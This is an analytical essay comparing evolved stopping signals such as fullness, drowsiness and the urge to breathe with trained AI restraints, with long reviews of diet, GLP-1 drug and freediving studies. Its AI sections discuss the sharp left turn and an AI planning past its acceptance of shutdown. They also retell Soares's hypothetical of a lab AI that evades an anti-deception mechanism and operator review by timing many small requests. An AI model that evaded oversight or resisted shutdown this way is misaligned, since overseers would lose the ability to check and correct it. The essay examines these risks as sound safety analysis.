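# Evolved stopping signals, human planning, and what they suggest about restraint in AI

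## The argument from human instincts to AI restraint

A stopping signal is a feeling or reflex that tends to end or prevent an activity before it does damage. Fullness ends a meal, breathlessness brings a diver to the surface, and drowsiness sends people to bed. People can also plan around these signals. Suppose a driver's eyes keep closing at midnight, with two hours of motorway left. She recognises the drowsiness, knows that coffee dulls it, and wants to get home, so she stops for a large cup and drives on. The drowsiness fades, but driving is still dangerous because her need for sleep has hardly changed.

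Some researchers who worry about advanced AI expect something similar to happen to the restraints that developers train into AI systems, such as a reluctance to deceive people or a readiness to accept shutdown. Their reasoning, put in steps, runs like this:

1. Natural selection gave people limits in the form of simple signals, which respond to something the body can easily sense and not to the danger itself.
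2. Human ancestors later acquired general planning: the ability to predict where actions lead and to search for the ones that bring about a wanted result.
3. People used that ability to find ways past the signals that stood between them and things they wanted.
4. Training may install limits in AI systems in much the same way, as simple reactions that happen to work in the situations that training covers.
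5. An AI that plans well enough may therefore get past its limits as people got past theirs.

### Signals, proxies and planners

Inclusive genetic fitness is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Natural selection favours whatever raises it, whether or not the organism knows this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, explain this with squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Squirrels with an urge to hide nuts survived more winters, so the urge spread. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to have descendants would need a brain that could connect cold, food and mating, and its ancestors had to survive winters long before any such brain existed. Human taste has the same kind of history.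 Sweetness was correlated with nutrition in the ancestral environment, and genes could link pleasure to sweetness far more easily than to a concept of nutrition.

Sweetness is a proxy for nutrition. A stopping signal also responds to a proxy, a quantity distinct from the danger the signal guards against. Drowsiness guards a driver against a crash, but it responds to her brain chemistry, which coffee changes.

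Whether a creature can take advantage of a gap like that depends on how it chooses what to do. *The Road to Wanting*, from the same supplement, starts with a thermostat, which will run the heater forever if its thermometer sticks at 67°F. A digger wasp is more capable, but its behavior is sometimes almost as rigid. The wasp leaves a cricket at the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp pulled the cricket straight in after two or three rounds.

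*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines the more flexible kind of system, an optimizer, as one that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. Plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, but people also search, so they do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers or deciding not to have children.

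A mind can hold a restraint in two forms. A heuristic limit is a triggered habit that doesn't depend on the agent caring about what it protects. Restraint can also be goal content, which means it is part of what the agent wants, so the agent's planning serves it. For example, one driver might pull over only because her eyes are closing, while another pulls over because she wants her passengers to arrive alive. Coffee solves the first driver's problem by keeping her eyes open. The second driver still has to ask whether coffee makes her safe to drive, and the cleverer she is, the better she will protect her passengers.

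Three things can happen to a signal once planners get to work on it:

- **Overridden.** People carry on although they feel the signal, or silence it on purpose, as the driver did with her coffee.
- **Exploited.** Somebody arranges the surroundings so that the signal comes late or weakly, usually for someone else's benefit. An employer who brightens the cab and fills the night with small tasks, so that drivers notice their tiredness later, is doing this.
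- **Kept.** People leave the signal in force, or they back it or replace it with a rule, a device or a drug that does the same work. A driver keeps hers if she pulls over, or if she fits an alarm that sounds when her eyelids droop.

### How training could install a limit

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts every parameter of a network slightly to reduce its error. The parameters are the numbers, billions or trillions of them in a large language model, that fix what the network does with its input. For each batch of text, as the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* describes, the procedure calculates how much better or worse the network's predictions would have been if each parameter had been a little different. Then it nudges each parameter in the direction that helps. In symbols,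 a parameter $w$ becomes

$$w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the error, $\partial L/\partial w$ is the rate at which the error changes as $w$ changes, and $\eta$ is a small step size.

That formula does not include the reason behind an output. If two inner arrangements do equally well on every training example, the error alone gives no reason to prefer either. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to walk through mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors, or it may walk competently to the red objects.

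A trained restraint could have the same ambiguity. Suppose developers penalize a model whenever they catch it deceiving them. It might come to want honesty. It might also come to avoid thoughts that resemble the ones that drew penalties, and on the training examples nobody could tell the difference. (Natural selection acts on genes and gradient descent acts on the network directly, so the two processes may well differ in what they install.)

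In a written debate in September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed how strong such a restraint would be. Ngo guessed that if training data broadly rewarded obedience, the default result would be a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. He acknowledged that people do plenty of things that contradict that instinct, but thought it was a pretty good starting point. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to explicitly maximize inclusive genetic fitness, which people do not have. Ngo replied that human ancestors could not understand genetic fitness, so it makes sense that evolution did not make them pursue it directly. Yudkowsky agreed that gradient descent works very differently from a search over genes, but argued that optimizing hard for one thing still produces things that correlate with it in context, rather than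 the thing itself. Each chose a human instinct that suited his forecast, which is a good reason to consider more than one.

### The sharp left turn

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) gave the forecast its best-known name, the "sharp left turn". This is a predicted stage at which an AI's abilities generalize widely but its trained good behaviour does not. Soares compares it to human eating and sex. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they could not reason about genetic fitness. Their human descendants can, but they still eat for pleasure, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

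Soares then imagines a company called OpenMind, which trains an AI in video games and simulations. Its staff teach the AI to let certain characters remove it from a game, hoping it will accept shutdown. They also teach it not to strip-mine in Minecraft, hoping it will keep its side effects small. The AI answers moral questions correctly, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then it starts to master fields far outside its training. Soares argues that its skills carry over because it learns the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking from many different tasks. He sees no equally strong force that would bring its aims in line with its makers' aims. Since staying in operation helps with almost any aim, he expects the AI's planning to override its acceptance of shutdown, which is only a trained reflex.

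He acknowledges that human developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the problem. A technical understanding of intelligence might reassure him, as might seeing AI systems pass certain thresholds of ability without such a turn, but good answers to moral questions would not. Others dispute the prediction, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than ability.

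Hunger and lust, though, are appetites that prompt action, while a trained restraint is meant to prevent it. People who use condoms still feel lust but avoid the reproduction it served. The tired driver, however, tries to suppress her tiredness itself. Her case is closer to AI restraint, because the worry is that a system will find a way around its own limit.

### Laziness and satiation

Yudkowsky and Soares answer readers who ask why developers should not simply build AIs that don't try very hard. Many people are lazy, and someone who only wants to lie in the sun is unlikely to become a tyrant. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, one of the answers for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks the reader to picture a person who hates doing any more work than necessary and sees a reasonable chance to create a much harder-working servant that will do all of it from now on. Building the servant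 is the lazy choice. Even someone who doesn't mind work, and just gets a job done and stops, might find building the servant about as easy as doing the job. A shorter answer, *Can we just make it lazy*, adds that an AI might "cure" its own laziness if doing so took little enough effort.

Laziness in people may also be partly an illusion. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile* says that many people who seem lazy perk up and grab resources when they play a board game, which suggests that they lack easy options in life more than interest. It also cites commercial pressure, because when some AIs acted a bit lazy, the companies retrained them to push harder.

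A large international project could still try to train restraint into an AI, using practice problems that penalize it for doing too much or for persisting when the effort is out of proportion. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would produce "something like a surface patch". They expect that the AI would talk and perform like an easily satisfied person, but that the disposition would give way once developers had pushed the AI to the point where it could cure cancer, or once it began to reflect on itself and modify itself. No such AI existed when they made this forecast. Their main reason for it is that "push on reality in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than "push a little, not too much, and build nothing else that pushes harder", which they present as a recurring lesson of research on the problem so far.

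Satiation looks like another way to get an AI to stop. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, and once she can breathe she gives oxygen no further thought and stockpiles none. That is a satiable wish. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answer *Can the AI be satisfied* argues that wishes of this sort do not help if even one other wish is insatiable. The arithmetic is short. Let an agent's total satisfaction be

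$$U = u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n + v$$

where each $u$ stops rising once the agent has enough of something, and $v$ keeps rising with the resources the agent controls. However many of the $u$ terms have levelled off, $U$ still rises with every further unit of resources, so the agent still prefers to have more.

Even a goal that sounds finite can behave like $v$. An AI whose only goal is to paint one car red could spend extra energy on checking that the car is red, and then on defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. On this view, complicated goals make the problem worse, because each additional wish could be one that never levels off.

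The sum gives this result only if no term in it falls as the agent takes more. An agent that actively wanted to leave other people's things alone would have such a term. Whether training can produce and preserve one is again the question of goal content. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* draws a more practical lesson from satiation. It argues that some unintended preferences may take little to satisfy, and that developers who refuse to satisfy them make a cooperative situation adversarial when they don't need to.

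### A trained aversion outflanked

The examples of the lazy person and the diver don't show how a restraint would fail from within. Soares described a mechanism for this in 2023, in a story about a laboratory.

An AI is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends batches of experiments to a biology lab that humans run. Its developers have trained it against deception with some success, and mechanisms inside the AI now detect the beginnings of a deceptive thought and shut it down. One day it writes an unusually long set of instructions. While checking them for problems, it notices that record-length messages have led to disproportionately long waits, and it extrapolates to a better than 1 percent chance that this message will lock up the lab for 200 years. The waits actually happen because operators read the long messages and decide whether to discard them.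 The developers kept the discarded cases out of the AI's memory, so it cannot learn that a rejection does little harm.

An AI tries to work out what causes the waits. It finds that they depend on length and novelty, and that they also vary with the style of the operators' questions that day. The natural next thought is how to avoid triggering a review, and the stopping mechanism interrupts the reasoning at that point.

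To the AI, this looks like a stalled line of reasoning, and it has general methods for those. It translates the problem into an abstract graph of nodes and weighted connections with a goal state, a format that has worked well for it in strategy games and network routing. Some nodes represent operators, and some weights represent how carefully they tend to check. A brute-force search of the graph returns a plan to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen much smaller requests first. The AI has found a way around its overseers without having any thought that the mechanism detects as deceptive. The mechanism had never operated on graphs, and training it to do so might damage the AI's ability to play games and route networks.

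Soares calls the story fanciful and much too specific. He uses it to argue that deception would in fact serve the AI's local objectives, and that a general problem-solver has many routes to that fact. A trained flinch blocks the routes that came up in training. In an extreme version, the AI writes a second AI to do the job and does not copy the flinch into it, as in the example of the lazy person's servant. Soares also draws a comparison with humans, arguing that people's refusal to stab a hundred civilians in a lineup is little evidence about whether they would drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands.

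He sees two ways to avoid this. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception really would not serve, so that it could ask itself whether to deceive them and correctly answer no. Or they could make sure that its thoughts never combine to produce deception, which he thinks would take a far deeper understanding of the AI's workings than a plan to penalize deception and hope for the best. One reader replied that the AI in the story was doomed because it applied all of its intelligence to the engineering problem and none to honesty. An AI that also wanted to be honest would look for accidental deception in its own plans and be glad to remove it. This proposal depends on what the AI wants, and the reader did not say how to train that reliably.

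### What a human case would have to show

Neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor Hubinger and colleagues rest their case on human biology. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lazy person and the sum of preferences as "attempts at valid simplifications" of a claim about the deep structure of planning, and elsewhere they advise care with biological analogies. Hubinger and colleagues call their own comparison with evolution an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but do not expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* instead reads the comparison with natural selection as the primary argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and offers breeding as a better analogy. Human evidence matters on either reading, because a claim about planners in general should hold for humans, the only advanced planners with a long record.

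Someone ignoring a feeling is weak evidence, because people sometimes act against any feeling. A case that supports the argument should show planning, in which people learned what triggers the signal, or found by trial what quiets it, and used that knowledge to carry on. The danger should remain after the signal has gone, since otherwise they have only corrected a false alarm. The override should also become more common, or go further, as knowledge and tools improve, because the forecast is about what happens when ability grows. Exploitation gives weaker support because, although it shows that a proxy is easy to fool, the person planning is usually not the person whose limit is bypassed.

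Evidence against the argument would come from people who know how to silence a signal and would gain by doing so, but leave it in force or even work to reinforce it. The strength of that evidence depends on their reasons. A climber who turns back below the summit wants to live, so her fear and her planning favor the same choice, and her case is weak evidence about a limit that no other goal supports. The strongest counterexample would be a limit that works purely as a habit, protects something its owner does not much care about, and requires her to give something up, yet still holds against skilled planning.

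People who sincerely wanted what a limit protected and still planned their way past it would also be evidence against the hope that goal content is enough for restraint. The driver with her coffee may be one example, since she wanted to get home alive.

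## Fullness: food design and appetite drugs

Most meals end because the eater feels full, usually with food still left. Fullness combines several signals that arrive at different speeds, and none of them measures energy directly. Researchers can weigh a plate before and after a meal, so they know fairly precisely how much more energy people take in when food is soft, dense or quick to eat. Many people now pay for drugs that strengthen the feeling of fullness.

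### How a meal ends

An early signal of fullness comes from nerve endings in the stomach wall, which respond to stretch as the stomach fills and send signals through the vagus nerve to the brainstem. Stretch depends on volume, so a litre of water stretches the stomach a lot despite containing no energy. The time food spends in the mouth also matters, and people who chew for longer tend to eat less.

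When fat and protein reach the small intestine, they trigger the release of the hormone cholecystokinin (CCK), which slows stomach emptying and helps to end the meal. Other gut cells release glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1) and peptide YY (PYY), which reduce appetite, while the stomach releases less ghrelin, a hormone that promotes hunger. *Satiety responsiveness following dietary exposure to ultra-processed foods* (van Bruinessen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which slow eating raised GLP-1 and PYY more, and suppressed ghrelin more, than fast eating did.

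Leptin works over days and weeks, too slowly to end a single meal. Fat cells release it roughly in proportion to the fat they store, so when people lose weight, their leptin falls and they get hungrier.

Stretch, chewing time and hormones are therefore proxies for energy intake, and the danger is taking in more energy than the body uses. The proxies can underestimate intake because rich food takes up little room. They also lag, because gut hormones respond only after food reaches the gut, and people keep eating in the meantime. Human ancestors probably seldom had months of surplus food, so fullness may have evolved mainly to stop them overloading the gut. If so, obesity is partly a danger that fullness did not evolve to prevent.

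### Twenty people on a hospital ward

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, tested how much this matters. Ten men and ten women lived on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for 28 days, eating an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for the other two, in random order. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made mostly from cheap ingredients and additives, with little whole food. The kitchen matched the two menus for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and served about twice the energy each person needed. Participants had up to an hour per meal to eat as much or as little as they liked.

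Participants ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg during their two weeks on it and lost 0.9 kg during their two weeks on the unprocessed diet. They rated both diets about equally pleasant, so better taste doesn't seem to explain the difference. They did eat the ultra-processed meals faster. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), who reanalysed the trial in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, give the speeds as 48 kcal a minute for the ultra-processed meals and 31 for the unprocessed ones.

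A small calculation shows why speed could matter. Let $E_0$ be the energy that is enough to bring on fullness, $q$ the energy eaten per minute, and $\tau$ the delay before the feeling arrives. The energy eaten by the end of the meal is then

$$E = E_0 + q\,\tau$$

Suppose 400 kcal is enough to make someone feel full, but the feeling arrives ten minutes late. Both numbers are invented, but they give meals of a realistic size. Someone eating 31 kcal a minute stops at 710 kcal, and someone eating 48 kcal a minute stops at 880. Both feel equally full when they stop, but the faster eater has had 170 kcal more. Over three meals the difference is 510 kcal, which is close to the trial's 508 only by coincidence. The delay produces this difference even though the signal in the example tracks energy perfectly.

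The speed $q$ is itself a product:

$$q = \text{grams per minute} \times \text{kcal per gram}$$

A manufacturer can raise the number of calories people eat per minute by making food softer, so that they swallow more grams a minute, or by removing water, so that each gram carries more energy. The ward trial did not separate these two effects. The kitchen had dissolved fibre supplements in the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals, so those meals matched the unprocessed ones in energy density only when drinks were included. Without drinks, the ultra-processed food offered had 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed food had 1.06.

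The trial had other weaknesses. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* points out that the two menus contained very different dishes, such as ravioli and baked cod, and there was no break between the diets. People whose eating sped up most tended to overeat most, but the correlation was moderate (0.45). Hall and colleagues also adjusted participants' hunger and fullness ratings for the energy eaten, so the ratings don't directly show that people stopped at the same fullness on both diets.

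### Texture and density, one at a time

In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) at Wageningen University in the Netherlands isolated the effect of texture. They gave 41 healthy adults two diets for two weeks each, with a two-week break in between. About 95% of the energy in both diets came from ultra-processed food. One diet had textures that people eat slowly, and the other had textures they eat quickly. The researchers matched the diets for portion size, energy density and how much people liked them. They served about three times a normal portion and filmed the weekday meals to measure eating speed.

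The participants thought the study was about protein and digestion, and only four guessed that it was about texture or eating speed. Eating rates differed by 43% on average between the diets. People ate 369 kcal a day less on the slower diet (95% confidence interval 221 to 517), and 37 of the 41 ate less on it. Their appetite ratings before and after meals differed between the diets by no more than 5 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. These ratings are better evidence than those from the ward that people can feel equally full on different amounts of energy.

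The faster diet got 33% of its energy from fat, against 22% for the slower one. Correcting for the fat served reduced the gap in intake to about 310 kcal, which is still large. Forde has taken speaking fees from PepsiCo, Ferrero and other food companies, and a public–private partnership paid for the trial. These ties matter little for the intake figures, which came from weighing plates, but the conclusion that texture matters more than processing suits manufacturers.

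If fullness depended only on how long people had been eating, they would have eaten 43% more food on the faster diet. They ate only 18% more by weight, so they made up for much of the extra speed without knowing anything had changed.

The NIH's follow-up trial varied energy density instead. Kevin Hall described its four diets, each lasting a week, in a talk titled *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*. One diet was minimally processed, and the other three took at least 80% of their energy from ultra-processed food. Those three differed in energy density and in their share of "hyperpalatable" foods, which exceed set thresholds for fat with sugar, fat with salt, or carbohydrate with salt. Despite the name, people do not necessarily find these foods more pleasant.

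| Diet | Kcal per gram, without drinks | Share of energy from hyperpalatable foods |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0.99 | 53% |
| Ultra-processed, dense, more hyperpalatable food | 1.95 | 74% |
| Ultra-processed, dense, less hyperpalatable food | 1.90 | 56% |
| Ultra-processed, less dense, less hyperpalatable food | 1.01 | 55% |

Hall described the results for the first half of the participants to Bonnie Liebman of the magazine *Nutrition Action*. They ate about 1,000 kcal a day more on the energy-dense diet with more hyperpalatable food than on the minimally processed diet. They also overate on the energy-dense diet with less hyperpalatable food, though perhaps by less. They did not overeat on the ultra-processed diet that was low in both energy density and hyperpalatable food. Hall later told the Institute of Food Technologists, in the interview *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research*,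 that the trial had finished and the main result had held. The exact effect sizes are provisional because a talk and two interviews give far less detail than a journal article.

In Hall's follow-up trial, people ate all four diets at about the same speed in grams per minute, so texture cannot explain the overeating in that trial. Energy per minute can still be part of the explanation, because people who eat energy-dense food at an ordinary pace take in energy quickly. In the 2019 trial, people ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and Hall isn't sure why that difference did not appear again.

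### Whether the signal still works

People might overeat such food because it arrives faster than the signal can respond, or because it damages the signal. The difference matters for the comparison with AI because a limit that still works under old conditions is easier to restore than one that is gone. Van Bruinessen and colleagues tested the Wageningen participants for damage to the signal. Participants ate the same 552 kcal breakfast of rice porridge and chocolate milk before the diets and again on day 11 or 12 of each. They rated their appetite for the next three hours, and 32 of them gave blood samples.

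The responses of the hormones GLP-1, PYY, ghrelin and pancreatic polypeptide did not change. Total fullness over the three hours was slightly lower after both ultra-processed diets than before them, and total hunger was slightly higher, but the ratings did not differ at any single time point. Van Bruinessen and colleagues suspect that the fixed breakfast may have seemed small after two weeks of very large portions. The fast and slow diets had the same effect on this test, although people had eaten 369 kcal a day more on the fast one.

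So the fullness signal seems to have still worked, at least over two weeks, but too slowly to keep up with the food. The participants were young and mostly lean, and they got about 45% of their energy from ultra-processed food before the trial, so the experiment cannot rule out damage to the signal from years of eating this way.

*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) reports a similar result. Twenty-seven people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on a diet that was 81% ultra-processed and two weeks on one with no ultra-processed food. The researchers set the amounts, so nobody could overeat during the diets. The group ate the same amount at a buffet after either diet. The 18- to 21-year-olds ate more after the ultra-processed diet, but that was an exploratory comparison within an already small group.

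### Evidence that people regulate well

Brunstrom and colleagues reanalyzed the 2019 data to find out why people took in so few calories on the unprocessed diet. They left out drinks and snacks and looked at each part of each meal. On the unprocessed diet, people ate 57% more food by weight but took in 330 fewer kcal a day. All twenty participants ate more by weight on that diet.

The average unprocessed meal weighed 666 grams and contained 719 kcal. If people stopped eating at a fixed weight of food, they would also have eaten 666 grams of the ultra-processed food, or about 1,300 kcal at 1.96 kcal per gram. They actually stopped at 424 grams, or 830 kcal. By eating less of the richer food, they avoided about four-fifths of the extra calories that stopping by weight alone would have added.

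Brunstrom and colleagues go further and propose a "nutritional intelligence" that leads people to seek out vitamins and minerals. On the unprocessed diet these came largely from fruit and vegetables, so people filled up on carrots and spinach and left pasta, cream and steak on the plate. In the ultra-processed meals, the same foods supplied both vitamins and calories, so people didn't have to choose between them. The foods richest in vitamin A were French toast sticks and pancakes. Brunstrom and colleagues compare this with pig farming. Farmers used to add pasture to a feed of soy and corn to prevent deficiencies. From the late 1940s they could fortify the feed instead, so they dropped the low-energy pasture and the pigs grew faster.

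The claim about vitamins is much less secure than the claim about weight. Participants ate 99% of the blueberries but only 25% of the side salad, which a liking for sweet food explains at least as well as a search for vitamins. Fibre is another possible explanation, because the two diets contained similar totals but about 77% of the fibre in the unprocessed meals was insoluble, against 16% in the others. A delayed signal that tracks energy would also make people eat a greater weight of the less energy-dense food, even if they weren't seeking vitamins. Brunstrom and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify mechanisms directly from their analysis and that others need to test the idea. The AFGC, an Australian food-industry association with an obvious interest in the matter, makes the same point about a reanalysis of twenty people.

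People can also lose weight on ultra-processed food. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* describes a British trial in which 55 adults with overweight or obesity spent eight weeks on each of two diets that followed the national healthy-eating guidelines. They lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. Food design therefore shifts the point at which people stop eating, by an amount that depends on the food, but leaves much of the regulation of eating in place.

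### The eater and the firm

The people in these trials ate until they felt full, but somebody else had chosen the texture and density of their food. Those who chose the food exploited the eaters' fullness signal, and the eaters did not plan a way around it themselves, so the trials give only weak support to the argument about planners.

Eaters can also plan ways to get around their own fullness. A weightlifter who wants to gain mass may drink milkshakes between meals because she has learned that drinks fill her less than solid food does. This usually takes effort, and most people who gain weight have no such plan.

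How much the firms plan is less clear. *Ultra-Processed Foods, MASLD, and Cognitive Aging* gives a common definition of ultra-processed foods as formulations designed to be convenient, durable, palatable and profitable. That definition doesn't mention fullness. Hall told IFT that drying food extends its shelf life by keeping bacteria from growing, and also concentrates the calories. The ultra-processed diet was also cheaper to make, with ingredients for 2,000 kcal a day of the 2019 meals costing $106 a week, compared with $151 for the unprocessed diet. A company that keeps the products that last, sell and cost little could end up with food that people overeat before they feel full, even if no one there had studied fullness.

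Others suspect that food companies exploit the delay in fullness deliberately. A recent lawsuit over "hyper-palatable" products, mentioned in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* (2026), has sharpened that dispute. The result for the eater is much the same either way, but intent matters to the argument about AI. Companies could exploit the limit unintentionally, just by selecting foods for something that happens to correlate with a late fullness signal, without any planner understanding the limit.

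### Drugs that bring the stop forward

Researchers have also used the same knowledge of gut hormones to develop drugs that strengthen fullness. Natural GLP-1 breaks down within minutes. Semaglutide, which activates the same receptors, lasts long enough to be injected once a week. Tirzepatide also activates the receptors for a second gut hormone, GIP. According to *Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (Marchetti, Campisano and colleagues, 2026), the drugs act on satiety and appetite pathways in the brain and, to varying degrees, slow the emptying of the stomach. People on them feel full sooner and eat less.

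Patients who take appetite drugs are a clear case of planners keeping a stopping signal. They have learned that they feel full too late, given the food around them, and they use a drug to feel full earlier. Most of them also want to be lighter or healthier, so their choice, like that of the climber who turns back, is weak evidence about whether people would keep a limit that served no other goal.

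In trials the drugs have typically taken off 15 to 20% of body weight. Several trials then followed people who stopped.

| Trial | Drug and time on it | Weight lost on the drug | After stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP 1 extension | Semaglutide, 68 weeks | 17% | Regained about two-thirds of the loss in a year |
| STEP 4 | Semaglutide, 20 weeks | 11% | Gained 6.9% in 48 weeks; those who continued lost another 7.9% |
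| SURMOUNT-4 | Tirzepatide, 36 weeks | 20% | Gained 14.0% in 52 weeks; those who continued lost another 5.5% |

STEP 4 and SURMOUNT-4 provide stronger evidence than the STEP 1 extension because they randomly assigned people to continue the drug or switch to a placebo. In the STEP 1 extension, everyone stopped the drug, and the lifestyle programme ended at the same time.

Budini, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, fitted a curve to six randomized trials with 3,236 participants. If $R(t)$ is the percentage of the lost weight that people have regained $t$ weeks after stopping, then

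$$R(t) = 75.3\,\bigl(1 - e^{-0.0302\,t}\bigr)$$

People regain weight quickly at first after stopping the drugs, then more slowly, with half of the eventual regain occurring in the first 23 weeks. Under the formula, regain reaches 60% of the lost weight at 52 weeks and levels off at about 75%. People would then keep off the remaining quarter permanently, but this plateau is an extrapolation because none of the six trials followed anyone for more than a year after stopping.

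Kow, Thiruchelvam and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Regain Trajectories After Discontinuation of Semaglutide or Tirzepatide*, assumed a constant rate of regain, which they estimated at about 1 kg a month, and got a more pessimistic forecast. In their model, people have regained 83% of the lost weight after a year and all of it after 15 months. The two analyses share most of their trials, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the shape of the curve each team chose. Both find that most of the lost weight returns within a year.

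Stopping the drug ends its effect on appetite, and the weight loss itself adds to the hunger. Marchetti and colleagues note that leptin falls and ghrelin rises after weight loss from any cause, although the withdrawal trials did not measure whether these changes drove the regain. People who lose weight without drugs also regain it. Hall told Liebman that contestants on the TV show *The Biggest Loser*, who competed for a $250,000 prize, had regained about two-thirds of their lost weight six years later.

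SURMOUNT-4 also bears on the hope that wanting the right outcome is enough for restraint. The participants who switched to placebo had just lost a fifth of their weight, and they went on receiving lifestyle counselling. They knew what to do, and presumably most of them wanted to keep the weight off. Only 16.6% of them still had at least 80% of their original loss a year later, compared with 89.5% of those who stayed on the drug. The trial did not measure motivation, and hunger is a strong competing want that an AI system may have no equivalent of. But for most of these people, a goal and good advice did not replace the signal. (Proposals to satiate AI preferences likewise depend on something that registers "enough" in time.)

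Other forms of planning help a little. In the S-LiTE trial, a year after treatment ended, people who had combined supervised exercise with liraglutide, an older GLP-1 drug, had kept off 5.1 kg more than people who had taken liraglutide alone. Many participants had dropped out by then, so the figure is uncertain. About half of those who start a GLP-1 drug stop within a year. Budini and colleagues attribute this mainly to gut side effects and limits on coverage by insurers and health services. In Britain, for instance, official guidance allows semaglutide for weight loss for at most two years.

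## The urge to breathe: breath-hold diving

The urge to breathe comes early, unlike fullness, which often comes after people have eaten more than they need. Someone holding her breath on a sofa usually gives up after about a minute, with plenty of oxygen left. Scientific American's *The Limits of Breath Holding* quotes the physiologist Schneider, who thought it "practically impossible" for people at sea level to hold their breath until they passed out. But freedivers, who dive on a single breath, now black out regularly in competitions.

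### How the signal works

During a breath-hold, oxygen runs down as the body uses it, and the carbon dioxide the body produces builds up. *The physiology of survival* (Baker, Jones and colleagues, 2025) explains how this leads to an urge to breathe. Carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic. Cells called chemoreceptors, in the brainstem and in large arteries of the neck and chest, respond to the rising acidity by stimulating the nerve centres that drive breathing. The chemoreceptors in the arteries also respond to low oxygen, but carbon dioxide normally has the larger effect.

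A breath-hold is easy at first. Then the diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, contracts as if to draw in air. *The application of breath-holding in sports* (Elia and Lemaître, 2025) calls this first involuntary breathing movement the physiological breaking point. A struggle phase follows, in which the contractions get stronger. It lasts until the person gives in and breathes, and its length depends as much on willpower as on blood chemistry.

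The danger is a lack of oxygen in the brain, so carbon dioxide is a proxy. It is a good proxy on land because every breath that clears carbon dioxide also brings in oxygen. The signal is also hard to ignore. Inhaling carbon dioxide can cause panic even in patients left almost fearless by damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear.

The urge to breathe also depends on how full the lungs are, not just on carbon dioxide. McCulloch, Gebhart and Schroer (2021), in *Large Lung Volumes Delay the Onset of the Physiological Breaking Point*, asked nine people without diving experience and seven underwater hockey players to hold their breath with their faces in water until they felt the urge to breathe. They lasted 59 seconds on average with full lungs and 32 seconds after a normal exhalation. They did not stop at a consistent level of carbon dioxide, and their oxygen saturation, the share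 of the blood's haemoglobin carrying oxygen, was still above 98%.

The breathing muscles seem to contribute to the urge too. *Prior oxygenation, but not chemoreflex responsiveness, determines breath‐hold duration during voluntary apnea* describes two volunteers who held their breath two to three times longer when a drug had paralysed almost all their muscles. Physiology News recounts a 1954 experiment by Fowler in which people who had reached their limit inhaled a gas mixture that could not sustain them. Their urge to breathe then eased enough for them to hold their breath a second or even a third time, although their worsening blood gases put them in more danger.

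### Learning to bear the contractions

Divers can train themselves to tolerate the signal and keep holding their breath. Greg Downey, an anthropologist who took up freediving as a hobby, reviewed freediving manuals for *Skill building in freediving as an example of embodied culture* (2024), and all of them discussed the contractions. Coaches tell novices that carrying on will not hurt them and that the discomfort fades with practice, and they teach relaxation and distraction. In one pool session Downey attended, the goal of an exercise was to reach a contraction and ideally hold on through several. Experts can endure more than a hundred contractions in a single hold.

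These divers feel the signal and keep holding their breath. It is less clear whether training also weakens the signal. Downey cites studies in which repeated exposure to carbon dioxide blunted the breathing response of several groups of divers. But *Advances in breath-hold diving research* describes an experiment in which elite divers and non-divers had the same urge to breathe and the same response to inhaled carbon dioxide. Downey also describes a study in which two weeks of training lengthened novices' breath-holds without delaying the struggle phase, so early progress, at least, seems to come from tolerating the signal.

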